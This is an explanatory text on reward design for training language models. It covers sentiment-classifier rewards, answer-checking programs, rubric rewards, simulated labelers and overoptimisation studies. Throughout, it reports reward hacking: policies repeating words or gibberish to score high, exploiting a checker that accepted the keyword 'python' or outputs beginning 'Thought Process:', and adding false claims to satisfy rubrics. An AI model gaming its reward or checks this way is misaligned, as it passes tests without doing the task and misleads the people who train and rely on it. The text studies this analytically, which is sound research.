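Using a fixed classifier's probability as a reward assumes that a surer classification means a better text. The classifier learned from two classes, so a mildly pleased review and an ecstatic one had the same label. Its probability measures how strongly the wording indicates the positive class. With balanced training data, the log odds estimate the logarithm of how many times more common such a text is among positive reviews than among negative ones. A sentence in which the father squeezes his daughter's hand might get 60%, and one in which he announces that he loves this wonderful hospital might get 99.9%. The second has more evidence of positivity, but few readers would think it better, or even happier.

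Using a fixed classifier as the reward assumes that the KL penalty can take care of everything else people want. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. Under the optimal policy, two continuations with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. So the penalty preserves the reference policy's fluency, but also its factual errors and clichés, and it can't improve the text in any respect that the reward ignores.

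When the rewards differ, a large enough difference can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives a fitting, sad sentence a probability of 0.9 and an absurdly cheerful one 0.01, and their rewards, the classifier's log odds, are −2 and 4. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes the cheerful sentence more than four times as often as the sad one, while with β at 2 it writes the sad one more than four times as often. But β is usually the same for all prompts, so a value high enough to keep the deathbed scene sad also limits how cheerful the policy can make an ordinary scene.

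Korbak and colleagues distinguish failures where the target distribution doesn't capture what people want from failures where the policy doesn't get close enough to the target. All four presuppositions concern the target, so longer training or a better algorithm won't help if they are false. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which adding a KL penalty produced more proxy reward at a given divergence than training without one, but no more true reward. In that experiment, at least, the penalty improved true quality no more than stopping early did.

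A classifier is better suited to goals that people can state exactly, such as Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never swear. The target there is the reference policy with all answers that contain swearing removed and the rest kept in their original proportions. A classifier also suits this goal because an answer without swearing doesn't get better when the classifier is more certain that it's clean.

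### The 77% comparison

Ziegler and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on 1,024 excerpts from novels. For each excerpt, they generated two continuations from a policy trained on 5,000 human choices and two from a policy trained on the Amazon classifier. Three labelers each picked the best of the four. The majority favoured the human-trained policy for 77% of excerpts.

With this many excerpts, sampling error is only about 2.6 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is how much the result would change if the researchers trained both policies again. They couldn't estimate this, so they published no error bars.

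Training on the classifier reward probably still improved the policy. The human-trained policy beat the reference policy for 88% of excerpts and the classifier-trained policy for 77%. If Bradley–Terry held for whole policies, those rates would mean score gaps of 2.0 and 1.2, so the classifier-trained policy would beat the reference policy about 69% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues don't report that comparison.

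Several differences between the two rewards could explain the human-trained policy's advantage:

- *Domain and goal.* The reward model learned from judgments of stories, made under instructions written for this task, and the classifier from product reviews.
- *Network.* The reward model began as a copy of a 36-layer language model. The classifier had six layers, so it may have understood stories less well whatever its labels.
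- *Judges.* As in the summarising task, the final labelers came from the same company as those who supplied the training choices, so the policy could gain from their quirks.
- *Divergence.* The researchers kept the human-trained policy near 10 nats from the reference policy but state no target for the classifier-trained one. A policy that moved less would have had less room to become happy, and one that moved more might have written less natural text.

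The result is good evidence that 5,000 judgments made for a task can be more useful than a large collection of labels made for a different task. It doesn't show that comparisons are better than absolute labels. To test that, labelers would have to mark single story continuations as happy or not, and researchers would have to train the same network on those marks and keep both policies at the same divergence.

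The more recent *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared reward models with a different kind of fixed score. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions, and a judging model, helped by small programs where possible, scored pairs of answers on every item. The answer with the higher weighted average became the chosen answer, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they had existing reward models choose between answers.

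| How the training pairs were chosen | IFEval, average | InFoBench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Both benchmarks test whether answers meet explicit requirements, as the checklists do. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares whole answers, the Skywork reward model did much better than the checklists. Whether the title's claim holds therefore depends on which tests one counts. Unlike a sentiment classifier, each checklist was written for the instruction at hand. This avoids the problem of borrowed labels, but someone, or some model, still has to state the goal in advance.

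### The five premises applied to a classifier

| Premise | Fixed classifier | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single scale | Avoids | Nobody compares texts, so no choices have to fit a ranking |
| 2. Strength from frequency | Shares | Certainty about the label stands for the amount of value |
| 3. Common scale | Hides in its labels | All reviewers must mean the same by "positive" |
| 4. Choice tracks quality | Hides in its labels | The label must indicate what the developer wants |
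| 5. Validity beyond the compared answers | Shares, in a stronger form | The score must hold for a kind of text that nobody labeled |

Avoiding premise 1 is a smaller advantage than it seems. A reviewer who loved a film's acting and hated its plot had to give one verdict, and the classifier learned only from that verdict. If people's preferences between films formed cycles, the cycles could not be detected from single labels.

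Premise 2 fails for a similar reason in both methods. Both convert confidence in a judgment into log odds and treat the result as an amount of value, even though an obvious difference may be unimportant. For example, labelers agree almost unanimously about an obvious typo, and a classifier labels a text full of stock praise with near certainty.

Premise 3 requires more of people when they give absolute labels than when they make comparisons. A strict reader and a lenient one can agree on which of two stories is happier, because each applies their own standard to both. But they may disagree about whether a single story is happy. A classifier trained on both readers' labels has to treat this difference in standards as noise.

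Reviews have one advantage under premise 4, which is that most reviewers have used the product or watched the film, whereas hired labelers rarely experience the consequences of their choices. A review may therefore be more trustworthy evidence about a product than a labeler's choice. The weakness of reviews is that the policy isn't writing about products that reviewers have used.

Premise 5 matters most for a borrowed classifier. The Amazon classifier was scoring text unlike its training data from the first story, whereas a reward model for stories does so only as the policy changes.

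### A frozen reward model is also a fixed proxy

A frozen reward model, like a classifier, is a fixed function whose errors the policy can exploit. The two still differ in where their labels came from and whether anyone will collect more.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should collect comparisons in batches and freeze the reward model between batches. If the policy has learned to write strings of happy adverbs, labelers will reject them in the next batch and the reward model can learn to score them lower.

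A developer could do the same for a classifier by having people mark the policy's stories as happy or unhappy and retraining on the new labels. The classifier would then be a reward model trained on absolute judgments, and no longer fixed. New human judgments therefore make it possible to correct the score, whether or not they are pairwise. They don't correct every error, since labelers can make the same mistakes in the second batch.

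Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theoretical reason why fresh judgments are necessary. They show that when a model is trained against a fixed automatic check, the information available during training is generally not enough to detect which rewarded answers are wrong. A rising reward doesn't show whether answers are getting better or merely passing the check more often. They propose auditing some answers for correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, which included a language model, partial auditing reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones.

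### Programs that check answers

A program that checks a mathematical answer against a known solution is a fixed classifier with two scores, 1 and 0. Although it can still misjudge an answer, it meets the assumptions much better than a sentiment classifier does, because the goal is explicit, "correct" means the same in training as in use, and an answer can't get a higher score by being more certainly correct.

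*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that match answers usually fail by rejecting correct ones, for instance when a model writes 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2. They recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers on average in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Tests of computer code tend to fail by accepting faulty programs, because a program can pass every test written for it and still be wrong.

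Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the program accepts and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. If both errors strike at random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − *m* and a wrong one earns *f*, so the difference between them is

$$J=1-f-m.$$

With 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, *J* is 0.85 instead of 1. Correct answers still receive more reward on average, so training usually moves in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which reduces *J* to 0.2. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards for 30% of questions.

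Errors that a policy can learn to trigger do far more damage. On artificial arithmetic tasks, a policy trained with a sound checker solved 85.6% of problems. When the checker also rewarded wrong answers that contained the keyword "python", the figure fell to 0.6%. In another study, the checker was a language model that tended to accept any answer that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

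Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform as a reward, which is another form of premise 5. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so their evidence is narrow in that respect.

A perfectly accurate check of the final answer still leaves out other things people want. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied decisions where the researchers could compute whether an explanation gave the true reasons. A reward based only on the outcome ranked faithful explanations above unfaithful ones no better than chance, with an error rate of 50.4%. The sentiment task relied on the KL penalty to protect qualities missing from the reward. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with programmatic checks often uses little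 or no KL penalty, so those qualities may be unprotected.

### Rubrics

A rubric reward combines a judging model's verdicts on separate criteria. If *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is 1 when the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that policies exploit rewards easily because a single score compresses a complicated goal too much, and that explicit criteria leave less room for exploitation. Explicit criteria also make it easier to see why an answer scored well. But training still adds the scores for each criterion into one number, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that this lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

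Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to the correct dose and 2 to each of five easy criteria, such as mentioning side effects and advising the reader to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong dose that meets every easy criterion scores 10/15, or 0.67. An answer with the correct dose and one easy criterion scores 7/15, or 0.47.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had three more capable models check the verdicts. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three models rejected. In the medical run with the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%.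 With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The rubrics caused problems even with the stronger judge. On medical questions, models that judged by the rubric chose the trained policy's answer for 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of models chose the original model's answer for 78.4% when they compared the answers without the rubric. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

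Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were poorly balanced. About 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. A policy can therefore gain reward by adding claims, some of them false. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers didn't train another policy on rebalanced rubrics.

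In this experiment, open-ended comparisons exposed a fault that the fixed criteria had missed. But all the judges were language models, and they may share biases that people don't have. The researchers also trained only one policy in each setting.

Developers can revise a rubric when they notice such faults. In the checklist experiment, early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers added an item to every checklist requiring that the answer address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and gave it the highest possible weight. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, so that the policy can't tailor its answers as closely to the judge's preferences. But this doesn't add missing criteria, so someone still has to read the policy's answers to find faults the rubric doesn't penalise.

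## Testing preference learning with simulated labelers

To test preference learning against a known truth, a researcher picks a scoring function, called the gold reward. It can be a sentiment classifier, even though that poorly captures what readers want from a story. The researcher then writes a program, the simulated labeler, that uses the gold reward to compare answers. The reward model, or a method such as DPO, is trained only on the labeler's recorded choices. After training, the researcher scores the policy's new answers with the gold reward to see how much of it the policy learned from the comparisons.

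With human labelers, the true reward of an answer is unknown, so if training produces a bad policy, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the labelers, the reward model or the reinforcement learning. In a simulation, the researcher can check each stage against the gold reward, repeat a run with the same labeler choices, and change one setting at a time.

Simulated labels are also cheaper than human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains that measuring how quality changes during training takes many human labels, because the effects are small and researchers need many measurements. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a cost of about $300 per thousand comparisons for human labelers and $6 for simulated ones.

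### A labeler that follows a sentiment classifier

Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds from their Amazon review classifier as the gold reward for continuing stories. Their simulated labeler always picked the continuation with the highest score. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near 8 nats, and repeated each run with five random seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, the policy earned nearly as much gold reward as one trained on the gold reward directly.

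This labeler never makes a mistake, so the continuation with the higher log odds wins every time, whether the difference is 0.1 or 10. The choices therefore don't determine the unit of the reward model's scores, but adjusting the KL penalty makes up for that. The experiment shows that comparisons can provide enough information about a reward to increase it, but it doesn't test whether they determine its unit.

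In the human version of the task, 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000. This doesn't mean that people's choices are more informative than the program's. Even a small shortfall in gold reward can show up in the simulation, whereas the human test only recorded which continuations people liked best. The human version also used a larger network and a different goal.

### Comparing algorithms on film reviews

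Rafailov and colleagues used a similar gold reward to compare DPO with other training algorithms. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of a film review, and the policy had to complete the review positively. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on film reviews and used it to generate four completions for each of 25,000 prompts. They then used an existing sentiment classifier to label all six pairs of completions for each prompt, which gave 150,000 comparisons.

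Comparing every pair among four completions takes six choices. Six independent choices can come out in 64 ways, 40 of which include a cycle. A labeler that follows one score can produce only the other 24, one for each ranking of the completions, so its six choices contain less information than six independent ones.

A policy can usually earn more reward by moving further from the reference policy, so comparing average rewards alone would be unfair. Rafailov and colleagues therefore did 22 training runs with different settings and measured both gold reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO reached a higher reward than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, at every level of divergence, including when PPO was trained on the gold reward.

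PPO with the gold reward lost no information through comparisons, so its lower result must come from weaker optimisation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO optimises efficiently on a simple task. It is much weaker evidence of how well comparisons represent a reward, and it doesn't test whether people's choices resemble the classifier's.

### How gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues designed their simulation to find when a learned score stops being a good guide. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and fitted the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest.

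They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which diverges from the reference policy by

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fit the gold reward:

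$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

*R* measures the improvement over the initial policy in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient *a* describes the initial gains, and *b* describes how quickly further optimisation erodes them. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

For best-of-*n*, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, gold reward would rise by 1.25 standard deviations at 6.25 nats, then return to its starting level at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at log d = a/b − 1, and the improvement disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is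 infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of *b*, so their scores remained useful for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy started with better answers, so it gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

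### Testing premise 5

Premise 5 fails when an answer's learned score rises while fresh judgments of it fall. In this experiment, the gold reward provides the fresh judgments, and they fall after the policy passes the peak. Inconsistent or mistaken labelers can't be the cause, because the simulated labeler followed the gold reward exactly.

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall either. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If an answer scores *x* above average on the proxy, its expected gold reward is above average by

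$$x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the variances are equal, gold reward increases half as fast as the proxy score but never decreases.

A decrease requires a different kind of error, one that grows as the policy moves away from the compared answers. For example, if longer answers are always better among those the labeler compared, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, even though answers eventually become too long. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to be the main reason for the decrease, but their experiment doesn't separate them from other departures from the simple noise model.

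Premise 5 is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. The learned score is a useful guide near the compared answers, and more comparisons or a larger reward model keep it useful farther from them. How far also depends on the optimization method, because best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning peak at very different divergences even with the same proxy.

### Later results on overoptimisation

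Policies trained with DPO can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Its gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. Penalising length didn't solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

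*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the highest achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped but had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they selected the best of up to 8,192 answers.

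Their theory treats the gold rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, the improvement in gold reward can't exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others. Choosing among those answers gives diminishing returns, since the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. The KL limit restricts the improvement separately, because a policy close to the reference policy can't concentrate on a few excellent answers.

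Under this theory, collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 extra nats of divergence. But the formula predicts a plateau in gold reward, so it doesn't explain the fall after the peak.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, but the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The relationship also held when Aouad and colleagues made the labeler follow Bradley–Terry, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

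Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore combines the benefit of more comparisons with the benefit of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and they leave tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

Collecting new comparisons during training should extend the range in which the score holds. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each of *k* rounds covers an equal distance *d*/*k* and that *a* and *b* don't change. Adding the rounds gives

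$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

The estimate is that a second round adds 0.69*bd* to the final gold reward and a third adds only 0.41*bd*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated labeler. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining slowed overoptimisation, but the gains shrank from round to round, which agrees with the general shape of the estimate.

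Accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data doesn't reliably predict this range. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that produce their verdicts as text. Versions that reasoned before answering did better on fixed tests than versions that only gave a verdict, but they usually trained worse policies, as measured by the gold reward. For some reward models, a version from partway through training gave better results than the final one. Larger reward models still tended to help, even when they were larger than the policy.

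### What the simulation settles in advance

A simulated labeler that follows a single gold reward leaves only one of the five premises open:

| Premise | In a simulation with one gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Single scale | True, because numbers can't form a cycle |
| 2. Strength from frequency | Settled by the error rule in the program |
| 3. Common scale | True, because every comparison uses the same score |
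| 4. Choice tracks quality | True, because the researcher defines quality as the gold reward |
| 5. Validity beyond the compared answers | Open to testing |

Adding random errors makes little difference. If the simulated labeler's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, premise 2 holds exactly. The labeler sometimes picks the worse answer, but it picks the better one more often, so premise 4 holds on average.

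A successful simulation is therefore not evidence that premises 1 to 4 hold for people, whose choices can differ greatly from a simulated labeler's. In the story experiment, the policy trained directly on the Amazon classifier was the ideal that training on simulated comparisons was meant to match, yet human labelers usually preferred the policy trained on people's choices.

Failures with simulated labelers are more informative than successes, because a method that can't learn from a perfectly consistent labeler is unlikely to do better with people. The fall in gold reward shows that premise 5 can fail even when the other premises hold, but the size of the fall may be different with human labelers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out the gap between what labelers choose and what they want. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another. All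 of theirs used the GPT-3 design, so the gold reward may have been easier for the proxies to imitate than human judgment. Aouad and colleagues reduced this similarity by using a Llama model for the gold reward and Qwen models for the proxies.

Researchers can also deliberately violate a premise. Shirali and colleagues did this for premise 3 by simulating three types of labeler who preferred texts of different lengths. Such an experiment shows how a method performs under a particular kind of disagreement, but not how common that disagreement is among people.

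### AlpacaFarm's varied and noisy labelers

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm to imitate human labelers more closely. They created 13 simulated labelers by combining different language models, prompts and examples, and reversed 25% of the choices at random during training. Without the reversals, the simulated labelers agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%).

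To check whether results in the simulation would carry over, Dubois and colleagues trained one set of policies on 10,000 simulated comparisons and another on 10,000 human ones. They evaluated the first set with simulated labelers and the second with people, measuring how often each policy's answers beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.98. This figure includes models the researchers didn't train, such as GPT-4, for which only the judges differed. Without those models, the correlation was 0.94 across only six methods, with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order.

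With AlpacaFarm's varied simulated labelers, as with human labelers, the win rate rose and then fell as training or best-of-*n* sampling pushed the learned score higher. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt as the labeler, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, although human labelers favoured PPO. The fall with human labelers is direct evidence against premise 5 in its unlimited form, because the same kind of judges supplied the training choices and the final verdicts.

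Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent human choices make the reward model less accurate and so contribute to overoptimisation. Inconsistency can't be necessary, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with a labeler that made no errors. The single GPT-4 labeler may only have delayed overoptimisation beyond the range that Dubois and colleagues tested.

The simulated labelers were much better at ranking methods than at replacing human training data. When people judged PPO policies trained on different sources of comparisons, the win rates against Davinci003 were:

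| Source of training comparisons | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Human labelers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the policy before PPO) | 44% |
| AlpacaFarm's varied and noisy labelers | 43% |

The more realistic labelers produced the worse policy. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between imitating human feedback and training a good model. They recommend a consistent labeler, such as the single GPT-4 prompt, for training a policy that people will use.

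AlpacaFarm's simulated labelers also differ from people in ways that matter for these assumptions. AlpacaFarm reverses a quarter of their choices at random, however large the difference between the two responses, whereas people probably make fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious. The reversals also keep any response from winning more than 75% of its comparisons with another in the long run, which limits the fitted reward gap between them to log 3, or about 1.1. The 13 simulated labelers use different models and prompts, but these differences are unlikely to reproduce the range of things that people want. Both simulated and human labelers preferred longer answers, but their agreement doesn't show that longer answers were better.

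### How well newer simulators match people

A simulated labeler that often agrees with individual people can still rank two methods differently than people do. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of summaries with people's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% with a simpler prompt. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often (70% against 67%) but ranked PPO ahead. The 47% is close enough to an even split that chance could explain the reversal, but the example shows how a small change in a simulated labeler can affect a comparison of algorithms.

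*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found the opposite in a more recent check. GPT-5-nano gave a policy a win rate of 68.5% on 200 examples, close to the 70.0% and 71.5% from two human judges. It disagreed with each judge on about a quarter of the examples, but many of the disagreements cancelled out. The human judges were two of the paper's authors, and the check covered only one training setup.

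Newer simulators are also designed to reproduce how people reach their judgments. *DxHF* (2025) describes four simulated labelers with different strategies, including one that compares the separate claims in each answer instead of the full texts. A language model first rates each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1. The program then chooses between the answers with some random error, and a setting controls how consistently it picks the better one. This error rule is called Boltzmann rationality, and for two answers it is Bradley–Terry with an adjustable noise level. Premise 2 still holds by construction, whichever strategy is simulated.

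*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on overoptimisation relied on synthetic setups, because researchers need to evaluate the policy continually during training. In the paper's own more realistic test, GPT-4o replaced the gold reward and, in place of people, compared answers from different stages of training.

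Another approach is to train a model to imitate particular users. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator for writing responses that a judge can't distinguish from a real user's. In automated tests, the trained 8-billion-parameter model imitated chat users far better than much larger general models, including GPT-5. GPT-5 did little better than the small model had before training. A simulator that writes like a user may still choose differently from that user between two answers, and testing this would require the user's own choices on the same pairs.

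## Classifier rewards in courses and tutorials

Collecting real comparisons is slow and expensive, so many courses and tutorials give students a ready-made score, often from a sentiment classifier, and go straight to reinforcement learning.

### The film-review notebook

The tutorial on positive film reviews is part of TRL, a Hugging Face library for post-training language models. Hugging Face took most of the tutorial's settings from Ziegler and colleagues' project on story continuations.

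| Part | Choice in the notebook |
|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-2 small, after one pass through a set of film reviews |
| Reference policy | A frozen copy of the same model |
| Prompts | The first 2 to 7 tokens of a review, drawn from 24,895 reviews |
| Answers | Completions of 4 to 15 tokens |
| Reward | The "positive" output of a film-review classifier, which reads the opening and the completion together |
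| KL penalty | A coefficient that starts at 0.2 and adjusts towards a divergence of 6 nats |
| Training | PPO on 79 batches of 256 completions |

The classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a small network for analysing text. Training the policy takes about two hours on one GPU. On a sample of 16 openings, the median reward rose from −0.55 to 2.48, close to the classifier's score for "this movie was really good!!". The mean rose only to 1.69, because some completions still scored badly. According to the notebook, the divergence has probably not settled at its target by the end of training, and a longer run or a larger starting coefficient would help. The policy therefore presumably moved further than intended.

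Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes the same experiment, and the company's site hosts logs of text written by such a policy. In one sample, the policy continued "This movie is the best" with "character I've ever seen. It's a loved fit movie", for a reward of 4.03. A fluent completion that called the film a great movie and an all-time favourite scored 4.12, so the broken grammar barely lowered the reward. After the opening "This movie was total cheese", a completion that highly recommended the film still scored −1.91, probably because the classifier scored the opening along with the completion.

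In one variant of Hugging Face's *Sentiment Examples*, the policy learns to write reviews with a requested sentiment. In 2026, the *TRL documentation* still listed a script that trains a model to continue text with positive sentiment, though it used an experimental trainer. The exercise is now a small part of the library, which covers more than 75 post-training methods according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026).

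### Full stops, film reviews and hate speech

ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety, starts with a simpler reward. arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, a companion guide to its exercises, describes how learners reward GPT-2 for the number of full stops in its text. Without a KL penalty, the policy fills its text with abbreviations such as "U.S.", version numbers such as "Python 2.7.12", and short, choppy sentences. A count of full stops obviously doesn't measure good writing, so learners can easily see the gap between the score and its purpose. The exercise then moves on to a sentiment reward, which the guide tells readers to skip.

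*Homework 2*, from a university course on language models, uses the same kinds of film-review models as the Hugging Face notebook. Students train a model to complete reviews from their first 64 tokens, with the classifier's probability of "positive" as the reward. The instructions say to assume that the classifier provides "ground truth" labels. The starter code has no KL penalty and uses REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO.

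A lab in an online course on generative AI trains a model to write less toxic summaries of conversations. The reward is the "not hate" output of a hate-speech classifier from Facebook. Learners train only 1.4% of the policy's parameters, and the run takes about 20 minutes. The improvement is modest, partly because the conversations weren't very toxic to begin with. The instructor warns that using the wrong one of the classifier's two outputs could make the text more toxic, as the reversed reward did in Ziegler and colleagues' project.

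### How the training loop works

These exercises show learners how a single score for a whole text changes the probability of each token. REINFORCE does this most directly. With θ as the policy's weights, α as the step size and *R* as the reward, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If *R* is a probability, it is never negative, so the update raises the probability of any completion the policy samples, even a poor one. If two sampled completions have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, the update pushes both probabilities up, the first slightly more. Subtracting a baseline of 0.8 from the rewards makes the update raise the first probability and lower the second. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the completion, the average update stays the same, but individual updates become much less noisy.

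PPO learns its baseline with a critic, a second output of the network that predicts the final reward before each token. In the version that arena-in-12-weeks describes for language models, a token's advantage is the change in this prediction after the policy writes the token, except that the last token's advantage is the final reward minus the last prediction. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 and the final reward is 2, the advantages are 0.3, −0.1 and 1.6. They add up to 1.8, which is the final reward minus the first prediction.

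PPO then updates the policy several times on the same batch, using the objective

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where *A* is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With ε at 0.2, as in the Hugging Face notebook, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% earns no further credit on that batch.

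Learners can easily confuse this clipping with the KL penalty. Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so small changes can build up. A rare token that became 20% more likely in each of the notebook's 79 batches would end up about 1.8 million times as likely as at the start. The KL penalty discourages such drift because it compares the policy with the original model throughout training. arena-in-12-weeks suggests training with and without the penalty while holding everything else fixed, which would show learners the penalty's effect.

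### How a policy exploits the score

A 2025 replication inspired by ARENA trained GPT-2 models to complete "This movie was really", using a film-review classifier's probability of "positive" as the reward. In one run, the policy kept repeating "to good to good" and scored about 0.95.

That run estimated advantages incorrectly. The program credited the final reward to every token, and the estimator then added the rewards from later tokens to those of earlier ones, so a reward of 1 on each of 40 tokens could count for as much as 40 at the first token. The critic's predictions became unstable, and another model trained with the same method produced negative text although the reward was for positive text. The gibberish is therefore weak evidence of what PPO normally does with a sentiment reward, but it does show that the classifier gives a very high score to text no reader would want.

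The author used a simpler advantage estimate to train models to write negative reviews. At a penalty coefficient of 2.5, the average reward rose by only about 0.10 over 200 rounds. Lowering the coefficient to 1 and increasing a bonus for variety raised the gain to about 0.65. Rewards rose faster at coefficients of 0.5 and 0.75, but the policies often repeated words such as "awful" and "terrible", and these reviews scored above 0.99. A more natural complaint that a film felt rushed scored 0.84. Other settings also differed between these runs, so the penalty can't explain all of the change.

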